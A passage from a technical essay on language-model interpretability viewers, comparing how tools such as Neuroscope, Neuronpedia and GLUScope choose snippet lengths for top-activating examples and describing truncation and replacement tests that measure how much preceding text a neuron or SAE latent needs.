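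The MLP neurons that the site added in November 2026 may have a window other than 128, as Neuronpedia's summary of the release doesn't give the length of the prompts.

### Other tools compared

A viewer for the neurons of Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, cuts the text both before the model reads it and when storing it. Its builders ran the model on 4 million 128-token segments from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each neuron, they ranked the segments by the neuron's activation at the 96th token alone and kept the top 32.

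Fixing the position gives every candidate about 95 tokens of earlier text, so no passage drops out of the top examples because its window started too late. Text 90 tokens before the peak is always inside the window, whereas it would be there only 30% of the time if the peak were at a random position. The drawback is that each segment supplies one candidate instead of 128, so the builders ran the model on 512 million tokens but compared only 4 million of them.

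They then saved 64 tokens of each top segment: 32 before the peak, the peak itself and 31 after it. The snippet leaves out roughly 64 tokens that the model received, any of which could be part of the context that drives the activation. A reader has to go back to FineWeb-Edu to see them.

The Pythia-12B dataset has 64 examples per neuron, each sixteen tokens long, and the peak can be at any position. In the list for its first neuron, nine of the 64 examples peak on the first token, so they have no earlier text. This suggests that whoever made the dataset fed the corpus to the model in pieces of sixteen tokens, in which case the average token had only 7.5 others before it. The text column stops at the peak, so a reader who wants the rest of the sixteen tokens has to decode the token numbers in the other columns.

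GLUScope leaves out much less of the earlier text. Its page stops two tokens after the peak but apparently shows everything before it, so if the peak is at token 700, the page shows 702 tokens. The corpus also seems to contain each document from its beginning, since the only cut Gerstner and Schütze mention is at the limit of 1,024 tokens. If so, the reader sees all the text that could have affected the activation. The drawbacks are that no unit receives more than 1,023 earlier tokens, and that a page with 256 examples of 300 tokens each would be as long as a short novel.

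In the table, all lengths are in tokens, and a dash means that the value is unclear.

| Tool | Year | Computation window | Stored text | Shown by default | Place of the peak | Whole window available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 2022 | 1,024 | 1,024 | — | — | yes, through DeepDecipher |
| DeepDecipher | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | anywhere | yes |
| Neuronpedia, SAE and transcoder pages | since 2023 | 128 | at most 128 | — | — | — |
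| Page by Apollo Research, in the style of sae_vis | — | — | — | 11 | 6th | — |
| Llama-3-8B neuron viewer | 2024 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 33rd | only in the corpus |
| Pythia-12B dataset | — | probably 16 | 16 | 1 to 16 | last | yes, as token numbers |
| GLUScope | 2026 | up to 1,024 | corpus index | start of text to two tokens after the peak | third from last | yes, in the published corpus |

OpenAI also published a neuron viewer in 2023. Garde and colleagues describe the explanations that OpenAI generated for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but don't give the length of the texts shown next to them. Gerstner and Schütze describe OpenAI's later viewer, part of its Transformer Debugger, and don't give a length either.

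### Text after the peak

In a causal model, text after the peak cannot affect the activation there, but it takes up almost half of a snippet centred on the peak. In the Llama-3-8B viewer, it accounts for 31 of the 64 tokens. A 64-token snippet ending at the peak would show 63 preceding tokens instead of 32, still fewer than the 95 or so available to the model.

But the later text can show what a unit helps the model predict, as it did for the neuron connected with "again". The page by Apollo Research in the table is another good example. Its layout resembles that of sae_vis, although the page doesn't name the tool, and each of its first snippets has five tokens on either side of the peak. That symmetry would fit a tool that ignores peaks within five tokens of either end of a sequence. The first snippet reads:

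> 3. In a **large** bowl, combine the broccoli

In the first eight snippets, the peaks are on "large", "annual", "5", "exp", "regular", "the", "s" and "in". It is hard to see what these have in common without the words that follow, which turn them into "large bowl", "annual Hogan Award", "5 best features", "exporter", "regular blender" and so on. The unit seems to be active when a noun phrase has started but its noun is still to come or only partly written.

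Nouns are so common in English that one will follow within a few words of almost any token, so the text of the snippets alone is weak evidence for this. The activations are better evidence because they fall sharply at the noun. In the recipe, they are 1.04 on "a", 1.50 on "large" and 0.36 on "bowl". In another snippet, they are 1.06 on "a", 1.38 on "regular" and 0.53 on "blender". Snippets that stopped at the peak would not have shown the fall.

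To show the unit's effect on the prediction directly, the page also lists, for each token, the five candidates for the next token whose scores the unit raised most and the five whose scores it lowered most. On "large", the candidates with raised scores include "theless", "ixel" and "bottleneck", which don't suggest a kitchen or any other clear subject. For this unit, the text after the peak is more useful than the list.

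The first one or two tokens after the peak normally show the next word, which the model was trying to predict. Further text mainly helps the reader recognise the subject, as "broccoli" does here, and a builder could often help the reader more by showing extra text before the peak instead.

Moving the snippet earlier in the text can also remove useful context. With five tokens on each side of "queen", the snippet from the chess passage would include "pawn", which shows that the subject is chess. With eight tokens before "queen" and two after, the snippet would be "in May. On Sunday she lost her queen to a", which leaves out "pawn" and still misses "chess" by one token.

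### The case for short snippets

Showing less of the earlier text makes a neuron's examples quicker to read and easier to compare. Neuroscope's 20,480 tokens per neuron correspond to around 15,000 English words, which would take about an hour to read. Twenty snippets of eleven tokens take about a minute and fit on one screen. Readers can find what the examples have in common much more easily when the snippets are lined up one above the other than when they have to read twenty long texts, because they will have half forgotten the first text by the time they reach the last.

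Many units also need very little context. In all 64 examples for the first neuron in the Pythia-12B dataset, the activation peaks on "Tri", the start of words such as "Trips" and "Triangle". The examples include text about boat trips, text about Birmingham's curry restaurants and a line of computer code, but the peak is always 2.478516, even in the nine examples where nothing comes before "Tri".

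The model's design explains this. In most GPT-style models, a layer's MLP comes after its attention block, but in Pythia models the two run in parallel on the same input. The first layer's MLP therefore receives only the current token's vector, with no information from earlier tokens. The reader needs to see only that token to interpret the MLP's neurons, so even a sixteen-token excerpt is longer than necessary.

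Later layers have no such guarantee, but the same pattern holds to some extent in the Llama-3-8B viewer. Its builders found neurons in the lower layers that responded to a single word or part of a word, and neurons higher up that responded to more abstract ideas, such as removing something to relieve a bad situation (layer 15). This would be a reason to use longer snippets for higher layers, but none of the tools in the table appears to do so.

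Long texts also contain more irrelevant patterns. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "liable", and "government" makes up one in 500 tokens of the corpus, independently of "liable". A snippet of eleven tokens has about a 2% chance of containing "government", so a page of 20 snippets would probably not contain it at all. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has an 87% chance, so about 17 of 20 examples would contain it, and a reader looking for common features could easily conclude that the neuron has something to do with politics. Dozens of other words are about as frequent as "government" in this example, and each could mislead the reader in the same way.

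An expandable snippet avoids most of this trade-off. The page can first show one line per example and let the reader open the rest of the window when that line makes no sense. The tool must have stored the window or its address, and the reader still has to find the few words that matter among a thousand.

DeepDecipher helps somewhat with that search because it can display a graph next to the long texts. The graph comes from a method called Neuron to Graph, which replaces tokens in a neuron's top examples and keeps those whose replacement most changes the activation at the peak. Garde and colleagues used these graphs to sort eight neurons of a small model that respond to "apple". Five were about the company, two were about the fruit, and one was ambiguous. When they published the paper, they had graphs for only one of DeepDecipher's 25 models.

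## Units driven by text the snippet does not show

For some units, a short snippet can show all the text that drives them. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched Meta's OPT models for token detectors, which are neurons that respond to between one and five tokens, whatever comes before them. A detector had to be active at least 95% of the times its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model they studied, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons, including one for "weather" and its variants.

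Other units respond to things a reader might need hundreds of tokens to notice, such as the text's variety of English or a phrase from a page earlier.

### Languages and types of document

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for context neurons, which are active on most tokens in one kind of text. They averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained a classifier to predict the sequence's language or source from a single neuron's average. They found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, among others. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar neuron for medical text.

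Such a unit can activate most strongly on a very common word. One neuron in Pythia-1B was active on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which also use that keyword. If the snippets were too short to identify the language, the neuron would look like a detector for "return".

Comparing one word across languages gives good evidence that the surrounding text matters, but that text may be close by. In Go, "return" usually follows a line break and some tabs, often with an opening brace before them, so the last few tokens may strongly suggest the language. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues also set single neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In their smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron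 raised it by only 0.2%. These experiments show that the models use the neurons for French, but not how far back the relevant French words are.

Readers will rarely misread a French unit, since nearly every snippet will be visibly French. The risk is greater when a few words can't identify the type of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes neuron 704 in the first layer of GPT2-Small, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "Scotland" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "baseball" lower it. Most short stretches of English contain no such word. If one token in a hundred identifies the variety, the five tokens before the peak contain a clue 5% of the time, and the previous 500 tokens contain one 99% of the time. A page of short snippets would show ordinary English, and a reader might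 well conclude that the neuron responds to whichever common word was at the peak.

Gibson also provides better evidence that earlier text matters. Gibson replaced the token at a given position with "the", left the other tokens unchanged, and measured how much six attention heads contributed to a neuron's input there. (A head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block, and each head chooses which positions to copy from in its own way.) Because the current token was always "the", any difference between two texts at the same position had to come from the earlier tokens. Gibson tested neurons for astronomy, religious text, British English and code, each with a control text and a text on which Gibson expected the neuron to be active. However, Gibson measured the heads' contribution to the neuron's input, while a viewer shows the neuron's activation, which also depends on the current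 token and the remaining heads.

### How distant text reaches a unit

The six heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. Gibson shows that their combined contribution to neuron j at position n is roughly a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

context_j ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ × c_j(xᵢ), for i from 1 to n

Here pᵢ is the share of attention that position i receives, and c_j(xᵢ) is a fixed contribution from the token at that position. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between this approximation and the true contribution was 0.95.

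Suppose 500 earlier tokens each receive a share of 0.002, ten of them are British spellings with a contribution of 50 each, and the rest contribute nothing. The sum is 10 × 0.002 × 50 = 1.0. Deleting one British spelling lowers it to about 0.9, so no single word is decisive, as "chess" was in the earlier example. An experimenter who changed one word at a time might conclude that the earlier text hardly matters, even though the ten spellings together produce the whole sum. Expanding the snippet wouldn't help much either, unless the reader noticed the ten spellings among the 500 tokens.

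Other heads pass on more specific information. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied how heads activate "next-token neurons", which help a model predict one particular word. To find these neurons, they compared each neuron's output vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, then took the forty neurons with the closest match in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

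They then ran the model on 10,000 prompts and kept the twenty with the highest peak activation for each neuron, as a viewer would. They trimmed each prompt from the beginning as far as they could while keeping at least 80% of the activation, and discarded it if it was still longer than 100 tokens. For each remaining prompt, they gave every head a score:

A = h · w_in

where h is the head's output and w_in is the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean, and looked more closely at heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts.

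One head helped to activate the neuron for "as" after "available as early" and "reach as high", but not after "such" or "so long". For the "number" neuron, one head helped in rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another in identification, as in "passport number". A viewer would put both kinds of "number" example in the same list of top examples, perhaps with similar activations, although different heads carried the information to the neuron.

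Neo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe what distinguished a head's active prompts from its inactive ones, then to classify ten new prompts using only that description. They scored each head by averaging the accuracy of GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" verdicts. The mean score across heads was 0.575, while guessing would give about 0.5. Clear cases like "as" and "number" are therefore not typical, or at least GPT-4 could not describe most heads nearly as well.

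When Neo and colleagues set a head's output to zero, the probability of the neuron's word fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models they tested, but small compared with the original probabilities. They note that other heads may have made up for the missing one. They measured the model's prediction but not the neuron's activation, so the test doesn't establish that the effect went through the neuron.

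The design also leaves out most distant text. Trimming could remove earlier words that accounted for up to a fifth of the activation, and the 100-token limit excluded the prompts that needed the most context. The study shows that attention heads can select specific context for a neuron, but the clearest cases involve words in the same phrase, and most snippets would include those words.

### Repeated phrases and broken patterns

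Some of the heads were active only when the neuron's word was about to follow a repeated phrase. One such prompt contained "How many minutes are there between 4:18 PM" and later repeated "How many minutes are there". The model can predict the next word by finding the first occurrence of the phrase and copying what came after it. Researchers call heads that do this induction heads.

A short snippet shows only the second occurrence of the repeated phrase. The reader sees a question about minutes in one example and someone who pays "huge amounts of money to go there" in the next. They won't find a common subject, because each example repeats a different phrase.

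GPT-4 made this mistake even though it received the whole trimmed prompts. It described the active prompts as having "a more complex context", or said they were longer. The length was a useful clue. Neo and colleagues call it an artefact of their trimming. The trimming probably stopped earlier on these prompts because deleting the first occurrence would have removed more than 20% of the activation. If so, the first occurrence was part of the context that drove the activation.

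A unit can also respond when a text breaks its own pattern. OpenAI's 2023 project to label the neurons of GPT-2 found a "pattern break neuron" and other context-sensitive neurons, according to the credits in Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Suppose such a neuron activates on a diary entry that begins with "The" after every earlier entry began with a day of the week. If the snippet leaves out the earlier entries, the reader sees only "The" at the start of a paragraph and concludes that the neuron responds to new paragraphs. The name "pattern break" isn't itself evidence that the neuron responds to broken patterns. An experimenter could test this by making all the earlier entries begin with "The" and checking whether the activation disappears.

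### Position in the text

Voita and colleagues recorded how often each OPT neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions, using Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. Some neurons were active only in certain ranges of positions, with the same pattern in all three kinds of text. This is strong evidence that these neurons respond to position, because the three kinds of text have little else in common at any given position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also found neurons in GPT-2 that depend on position.

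The top examples for a unit that responds to token position look like random text. The reader may dismiss the unit as uninterpretable or, if the corpus is mostly news, decide that it responds to journalism. Most snippets don't show how many tokens came before the peak, which would explain the activations.

Earlier text affects a position unit only through its length. Deleting fifty earlier tokens moves the peak fifty tokens later in the text and may turn the unit off, whereas replacing them with fifty other tokens should make little difference. An experimenter who only deletes text could therefore mistake a position unit for one that depends on content. Position is counted from the start of the computation window, not the document. With prompts of 128 tokens, a neuron that is active only between positions 1,000 and 1,200 would have no real examples.

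Units that are active near the start of a text are particularly hard to interpret. Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that were active only at the first few positions. Neuronpedia users commented that some units seem to be active after the end-of-document marker, and guessed that a change of topic might be involved. The marker, a low position number or a new topic could be the cause, and the three often occur together.

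Corpora in which several documents share one window can help separate these causes. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* includes a latent of the model Gemma-2B that GPT-4o labelled "the beginning of a new text or document". The example shows the end of a text about a Toyota Tacoma, a marker that opens a new text, and "2008 Saab". If the peak is at the marker or just after it, as the label suggests, the unit was active some way into the window and with little change of topic. The marker is then the most likely cause, although one example is weak evidence.

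### Open quotations, code comments and speakers

A model may also need to track whether a quotation or bracket is still open. As Voita and colleagues mention, Karpathy, Johnson and Li found units in recurrent networks in 2015 that tracked quotations, brackets and line length. Recurrent networks process one token at a time and carry information about earlier tokens in an internal state, so that state needs some record of an open quotation. Models with attention can instead get this information from the opening mark itself. The older results make such units plausible in GPT-style models but don't show that they exist there.

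Suppose a unit is active throughout quotations, and a news story quotes a witness for 300 words. A snippet from the middle might include "I was standing by the door" but no quotation marks. Readers would probably think the unit responds to first-person narration. Similarly, a unit that tracks an open bracket in code might look like a detector for commas or numbers if the snippet omits the bracket.

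A neuron's activation can also depend on the type of section a word is in, and that section may begin before the snippet. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues report that many of their code neurons were inactive inside comments, which are programmers' notes to other people. If a comment begins thirty lines before the snippet, the reader sees that the neuron is inactive on text from a code file, but doesn't see where the comment starts. The nearby words may still explain the inactivity, because comments often look like ordinary prose.

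In a chat, a marker before each message gives the speaker's role. A unit active only while the assistant is speaking would have snippets full of polite explanations. The marker could be 400 tokens earlier, outside the snippet, so a reader might label the unit "helpful advice". Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced pages for latents of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that include examples from chats and other text and can display the markers as roles. This helps if the page shows enough text to include the marker. To confirm that a unit tracks the speaker, an experimenter would have to change the role and keep the message the same.

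The same announcement introduced a display for Temporal Feature Analysis, a method by Lubana, Rager, Hindupur and colleagues that is meant to capture both contextual and local information in a model's vectors. The distinction matters because local information alone can keep a latent active over a long span. The DNA latent that Bricken and colleagues described, for example, could stay active for hundreds of tokens because every few tokens look like DNA. A quotation latent could stay active for just as long, but in the middle of the quotation it would depend on a distant quotation mark.

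### When longer text suggests a false cause

Longer snippets can also mislead, because readers may describe a neuron by context that may not affect it. Neuron 456 in Neuroscope is active on "the" after "love". If a long snippet shows people praising each other's handmade cards, the reader naturally adds craft blogs to the description.

The genre may affect the neuron's activation. Even a one-layer model has attention heads that could gather craft words from earlier in the text, much as the heads in GPT2-Small gather British spellings. But people who comment on craft blogs may write "love the" more often than most people, in which case a neuron that responded only to the phrase would also have many examples from these blogs.

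Suppose 30% of all instances of "love the" in the corpus come from craft blogs. A neuron that responded only to this phrase would activate equally on every instance, so about six of its top twenty examples would come from craft blogs. If all twenty did, something besides the phrase would almost certainly be affecting the activation. It might not be the topic of crafts, because blog comments also tend to have short sentences and many exclamation marks, and either could raise the activation.

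Even if crafts do matter, the list of top examples can greatly exaggerate how much. Suppose "love the" produces an activation of 5.0 in any text, and craft words add 0.2. All twenty top examples will come from craft blogs, as long as the corpus contains twenty such examples, although the craft words contribute only about 4% of the activation. A reader of that list might expect the neuron to be inactive on "love the" in a restaurant review, but its activation there would still be 5.0.

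To find out whether earlier text drives a unit, the experimenter has to put the same phrase after other kinds of text and compare the activations, because no snippet can settle this, whatever its length. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses two tests. The first is a suitable standard here, and checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its description and only on those. The top examples cannot show that it is active only on those texts, since they leave out the texts on which it was less active. The second test checks whether the neuron has the causal role in the model that the description implies.

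Neuronpedia has two labels for one latent of GPT2-Small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to transitions in a text, particularly interruptions such as "Story continues below advertisement", while a user described it as responding to the space before a capitalised word. Neither label has a score. Both patterns are common on news pages, so GPT-4 Turbo may have read too much into the genre, or the user may have overlooked its effect. Testing the latent on capitalised words in a cookery book would be a good first step.

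### Signs that context is missing

The most useful sign is a pair of snippets that are identical up to the peak but have very different activations. In the invented chess example, "she lost her queen" has an activation of 6.8 when the text is about chess and 0.5 when it is about beekeeping. Later text can't affect the activation in a causal model, so the difference normally comes from before the snippet, though it could be a difference in position rather than content. The tokens may also differ in ways the page doesn't show, since "queen" with a leading space is usually a different token from "queen" without one, and some tools replace line breaks with spaces.

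Readers will seldom find such a pair among the top examples, because the unit activates too weakly on the passage about bees. They have a better chance if the viewer also shows examples with weaker activations. If the viewer has a test field, they can enter the snippet alone and see whether the activation falls. A fall would suggest that the unit depends on text outside the snippet, but this test also moves the peak close to the start of the window, which could turn off a position unit.

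A related sign is a token that has a high activation in one snippet and zero in another, as with "return" in Go and in other languages. Often the visible text explains the difference, for instance when the unit activates only right after a certain word. Some SAEs also keep only the largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero, so a latent can be zero because others are stronger. Missing context is a more likely explanation if the preceding tokens in the two snippets also match.

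A list of examples with no common pattern is the weakest sign, because position units, units with almost no activation and units that respond to several unrelated things also produce such lists. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron in their smallest model that was active on many unrelated word sequences. With a much larger corpus, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples peaked inside German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron's page could therefore look incoherent or clear depending on the size of the corpus, even though the words that drove it were close to the peak in both cases.

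The examples may also be more alike in how the unit affects the model's prediction than in their text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues describe a neuron that makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and others that change how certain the prediction is. On one Neuronpedia page, the peak tokens included "site", "for", "aid" and an equals sign. The model labelling the unit found no pattern in these, so it looked at the tokens after them, where "identifying" occurred several times. Those tokens are a reasonable place to look, but a few repeats of one word are weak evidence of a pattern.

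Neuronpedia describes neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT2-Small as apparently "non-responsive", with no specific pattern or word that activates it. Gibson found hundreds of neurons in this layer that respond to the surrounding text. Neuron 2771 may be one of them, or it may respond to position or to nothing. An experimenter could replace the opening of a long text with an unrelated one of the same length. A large change in the activation would suggest that the neuron responds to the content of the opening. If the activation was clearly above zero to begin with and stayed the same, the neuron could still be responding to position.

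## Measuring how much preceding text a unit needs

An experimenter can measure how much preceding text a unit needs by giving the model progressively less of it. Neel Nanda, who created Neuroscope, recommends feeding in only the last k tokens, ending at the token where the neuron activates most, and seeing how small k can get before the neuron stops activating much. The test works for any unit in a causal model and takes only a few extra runs per example.

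### The retained share and the needed length

If the peak is at position p, the share of the activation that remains with k tokens is

r(k) = a(last k tokens up to p) / a(all p tokens)

The count k includes the peak token, so k = 1 means the peak token alone, and r(p) is always 1. The full activation has to be clearly above zero, because for a unit whose activations are only rounding errors, r(k) would be the ratio of two errors.

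The needed length, k*, is the smallest k from which r stays at or above a chosen level, such as 0.5, all the way up to the full text. Take an invented example with its peak at token 512 and a full activation of 8.0:

| k | Activation at the peak | r(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 128 | 7.8 | 98% |
| 512 | 8.0 | 100% |

The activation passes 4.0, half of its full value, between 32 and 128 tokens. So k* lies between 33 and 128, provided the activation doesn't dip below 4.0 again at some untested length above 128. A snippet with 12 tokens before the peak leaves out the cause, and expanding it to 31 tokens before the peak would still show only text that produces 14% of the activation.

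If the activation crosses 4.0 only once, seven more runs are enough to find k* exactly, because each run can halve the remaining range. Testing every length from 1 to 512 would take 131,328 tokens per example, while doubling k from 1 to 512 takes 1,023. For a page of twenty examples, testing every length would take 2.6 million tokens, nearly as much text as Neuronpedia runs for a whole set of latents.

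A viewer that shows b tokens before the peak could report, for each unit, the share of examples with k* no greater than b + 1. Suppose 6 of a unit's 20 examples have a k* of 13 or less, 3 have a k* between 14 and 64, and the other 11 have a k* above 64. With 12 tokens before the peak, the page could print "snippet sufficient in 6 of 20 examples", and the reader would know to expand the snippets. Showing 63 tokens before the peak would raise the figure only to 9 of 20.

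The tool can also use an approximation that takes less compute. It runs the model once on each snippet, up to the peak, and counts how many snippets keep at least half of their activation. This takes 260 tokens per unit. None of the tools compared earlier appears to print such a figure. On a page made with 128-token prompts, no example can have a k* above 128, even if the unit might need more preceding text in a longer document.

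### A neuron with a known answer

Before trusting these numbers, an experimenter can try the test on a neuron whose k* is known. For example, the first neuron in the Pythia-12B dataset has a k* of 1, because its activation on "Tri" is 2.478516 both with no earlier text and after "the Arc de". The second neuron's activation on "Kn" is 2.839844 both at the start of a text and after thirteen tokens of computer code. Both values are multiples of 1/512, which suggests that the dataset's makers stored them as 16-bit numbers, so a difference of less than about 0.002 might not show.

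The parallel design described earlier predicts an exact match. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, confirms the design, and Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, write the output of a layer in a related model as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

Here x is the layer's input, LN₁ and LN₂ are normalisation steps and FF is the MLP. In the first layer, x contains only the current token and not its position, because both models use rotary embeddings, which introduce position only inside the attention block. Earlier text and position therefore cannot change the activation of a neuron in the first layer's MLP.

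If r(k) for such a neuron differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the experimenter's code has a mistake, such as cutting one token too many. This control can't detect the problems below, because none of them affect a neuron that ignores its context. The control isn't available in GPT-2, because the model's first attention block runs before its first MLP.

### What can distort the result

In many models, the vector at the first position is far larger than the others, whichever token is there. At k = 1 the peak token is in that position, so even a unit that needs no context might have an r(1) of 0.1 or 5. A few extreme tokens can change a measurement considerably. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), excluding 0.8% of tokens, which may not all have been first tokens, changed a measure of an SAE's reconstruction error from 1.10 to 0.21 in layer 7 and from 0.15 to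 0.28 in layer 18. If the model normally receives a marker at the start of a text, the experimenter can put that marker before the last k tokens, so that the peak token is never first.

Cutting preceding text also moves the peak to an earlier position, which can turn off a position unit, especially in models like GPT-2 that add a different learned vector at each position. Models with rotary embeddings are less vulnerable because, as Black and colleagues explain, position affects attention between two tokens only through the distance between them, and a cut doesn't change the distances among the remaining tokens.

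The shortened text will usually start in the middle of a sentence, or sometimes a word, and the model may process this fragment as a different kind of text. Liu and Ding had models predict a word from either a few nearby words or the full text, and found that sentence boundaries strongly affected how much earlier text the models used (*Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*). An experimenter could therefore try cuts at the starts of sentences as well as at fixed values of k, and be suspicious if adding or removing one token changes the activation a lot.

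A related mistake is to cut the text as a string of characters and convert it to tokens again. Black and colleagues point out that GPT-2's tokeniser treats a word at the start of a string as if it had no space before it. The experimenter would then test "queen" instead of the original token, which was "queen" with a leading space. Cutting the list of tokens instead avoids this.

Removing context can also raise the activation. A unit that responds to royalty might be active on "queen" alone but much less active when "chess" appears earlier in the text. Its r(k) would be above 1 at small k. Such cases should be less common among top examples than elsewhere, because a passage that suppresses the unit is unlikely to be a top example. Selecting for high activation also favours passages whose context raises it, so k* may be larger in top examples than in ordinary text.

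k* gives the length of text that is enough in a given passage, but earlier text may also contribute. Suppose a passage mentions "chess" 40 tokens before "queen" and "bishop" five tokens before it, and either word alone is enough to activate the unit. Then k* is 6, but the unit would be just as active without "bishop", because "chess" would still activate it.

### Cutting the opening or replacing it

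The experimenter can replace the opening with unrelated text of the same length instead of deleting it. The peak then stays at the same position, far from the first token. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows …*, also swapped words rather than removing them to measure how far back text still affects a model's responses.

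The two tests can disagree sharply for a unit that averages over a long text. One example is the neuron in GPT2-Small that distinguishes British from American English. Take the earlier calculation, with ten British spellings among 500 tokens and a contribution of 50 each. Suppose there is one such spelling in every 50 tokens, and the heads always spread their attention evenly:

| Text before the peak | British spellings | Contribution |
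|---|---|---|
| All 500 tokens | 10 | 10 × 50 / 500 = 1.0 |
| Only the last 50 tokens | 1 | 1 × 50 / 50 = 1.0 |
| 450 neutral tokens, then the last 50 | 1 | 1 × 50 / 500 = 0.1 |

Cutting the text from 500 tokens to the last 50 changes nothing, because the heads now divide their attention among fewer tokens and the one remaining spelling counts ten times as much. An experimenter who just cut the text would wrongly conclude that the neuron depends only on those 50 tokens. Replacing the first 450 tokens instead removes 90% of the contribution, which shows that the neuron was using all 500.

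The replacement text may itself contain something that drives or suppresses the unit. For example, American spellings in the opening would lower this neuron's input more than neutral text does. The experimenter should therefore try several replacements and average the results. The sudden change of subject where the two texts meet could also affect some units, whichever replacement is used.

Another option is to shuffle the earlier words. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) compared intact and shuffled context at twelve lengths from 0 to 1,024 tokens. It measured how well two language models predicted the next 30 tokens, but the same design would work for a unit's activation. If shuffling the earlier words doesn't change the activation but replacing them does, the unit depends on which words occur there, not on their order.

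*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) tested single units of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, by giving the network the same text after different openings and measuring how long the difference in each unit's activation lasted. For most units, the difference lasted about as long whether the opening was shuffled or replaced with another passage from the corpus. In a smaller group, almost all with a long memory, it lasted longer after the replacement. These units seem to need coherent text, not just the right words, to carry information forward. Units in models with attention may behave differently.

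An experimenter can cut the opening in one test, replace it in another, and compare the results. If the activation falls in both tests, the unit almost certainly needs something in the opening. If it falls only after the cut, the likely causes are the new position or the abrupt start. If it falls only after the replacement, the unit may be averaging over the text, or the new opening may be suppressing it.

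### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built truncation into the automatic method that produced DeepDecipher's graphs. They applied it to every neuron of a small six-layer model, using Neuroscope's top examples. For each example, the program starts with the peak token alone and adds earlier tokens one at a time. It reruns the model after each addition and stops once the activation at the peak token is at least half its value in the full text. They chose the threshold of one half by trial.

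This rule can give a shorter length than k*, because it stops the first time the activation reaches the threshold. Suppose r(k) is 0.1 at one token, 0.7 at two, 0.3 at eight and 1.0 at 64. The program stops at two tokens, even though the activation drops again by eight. By the definition above, k* is between 9 and 64. The program finds the shortest text that activates the neuron, which suits a search for triggers, but k* is safer for deciding how much text a viewer should show.

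Foote and colleagues then replaced the remaining earlier tokens one by one with a padding token to see which affected the neuron's activation, and combined the results into a graph that predicts where the neuron will be active. They built each graph from ten examples and tested it on another ten. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were predicted. F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A table of the tokens on which the neuron had been active, which ignored context, scored 0.53 in the first layer and 0.27 in the last. Including context tokens improved predictions in both layers, but ten examples captured much less of what neurons in the last layer do.

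Later neurons also respond to a wider range of tokens, so the fall alone doesn't show that they need longer context. An experiment by Foote and colleagues gives better evidence. They removed earlier tokens step by step and averaged the activation over 100 neurons from each layer. In later layers, the activation depended on text further back.

The averages change smoothly, but single neurons tend to jump when the preceding text becomes long enough to include an important token. One neuron in the fifth of the six layers depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and, further back, on "idae", the ending of names such as Gekkonidae, the gecko family. The distance to "idae" varied between texts, so no fixed snippet length would be right for this neuron, and the average for its layer would be a poor guide to how much text to show.

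### How common long context is

There seems to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 that measures k* for a large sample of units, though a little-known one may exist. The closest result is a by-product of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), which studied how reliably SAE latents activate on texts similar to their examples. The researchers collected examples from 128-token sequences and shortened each to the active token and ten tokens on either side. Many latents then failed to activate on their own examples.

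Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it had at least 15 examples in two million tokens of text and at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. In one group of SAEs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, they excluded 35% of latents on average. In GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the excluded share ranged from 51% for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 79% for those with a million.

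These percentages probably include latents that failed only because they were too rare, so they don't measure the share of latents that need more than ten earlier tokens. In one of the largest SAEs, 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents passed both requirements, which gives the same 79% failure rate. Larger SAEs usually have more rare latents, which could explain much of the rise from 51% to 79%. The test also checks only whether a latent is active at all. GemmaScope's SAEs set any activation below a threshold to zero, so a weak latent could fail after a modest drop in activation, while a strong one could lose 80% and still pass.

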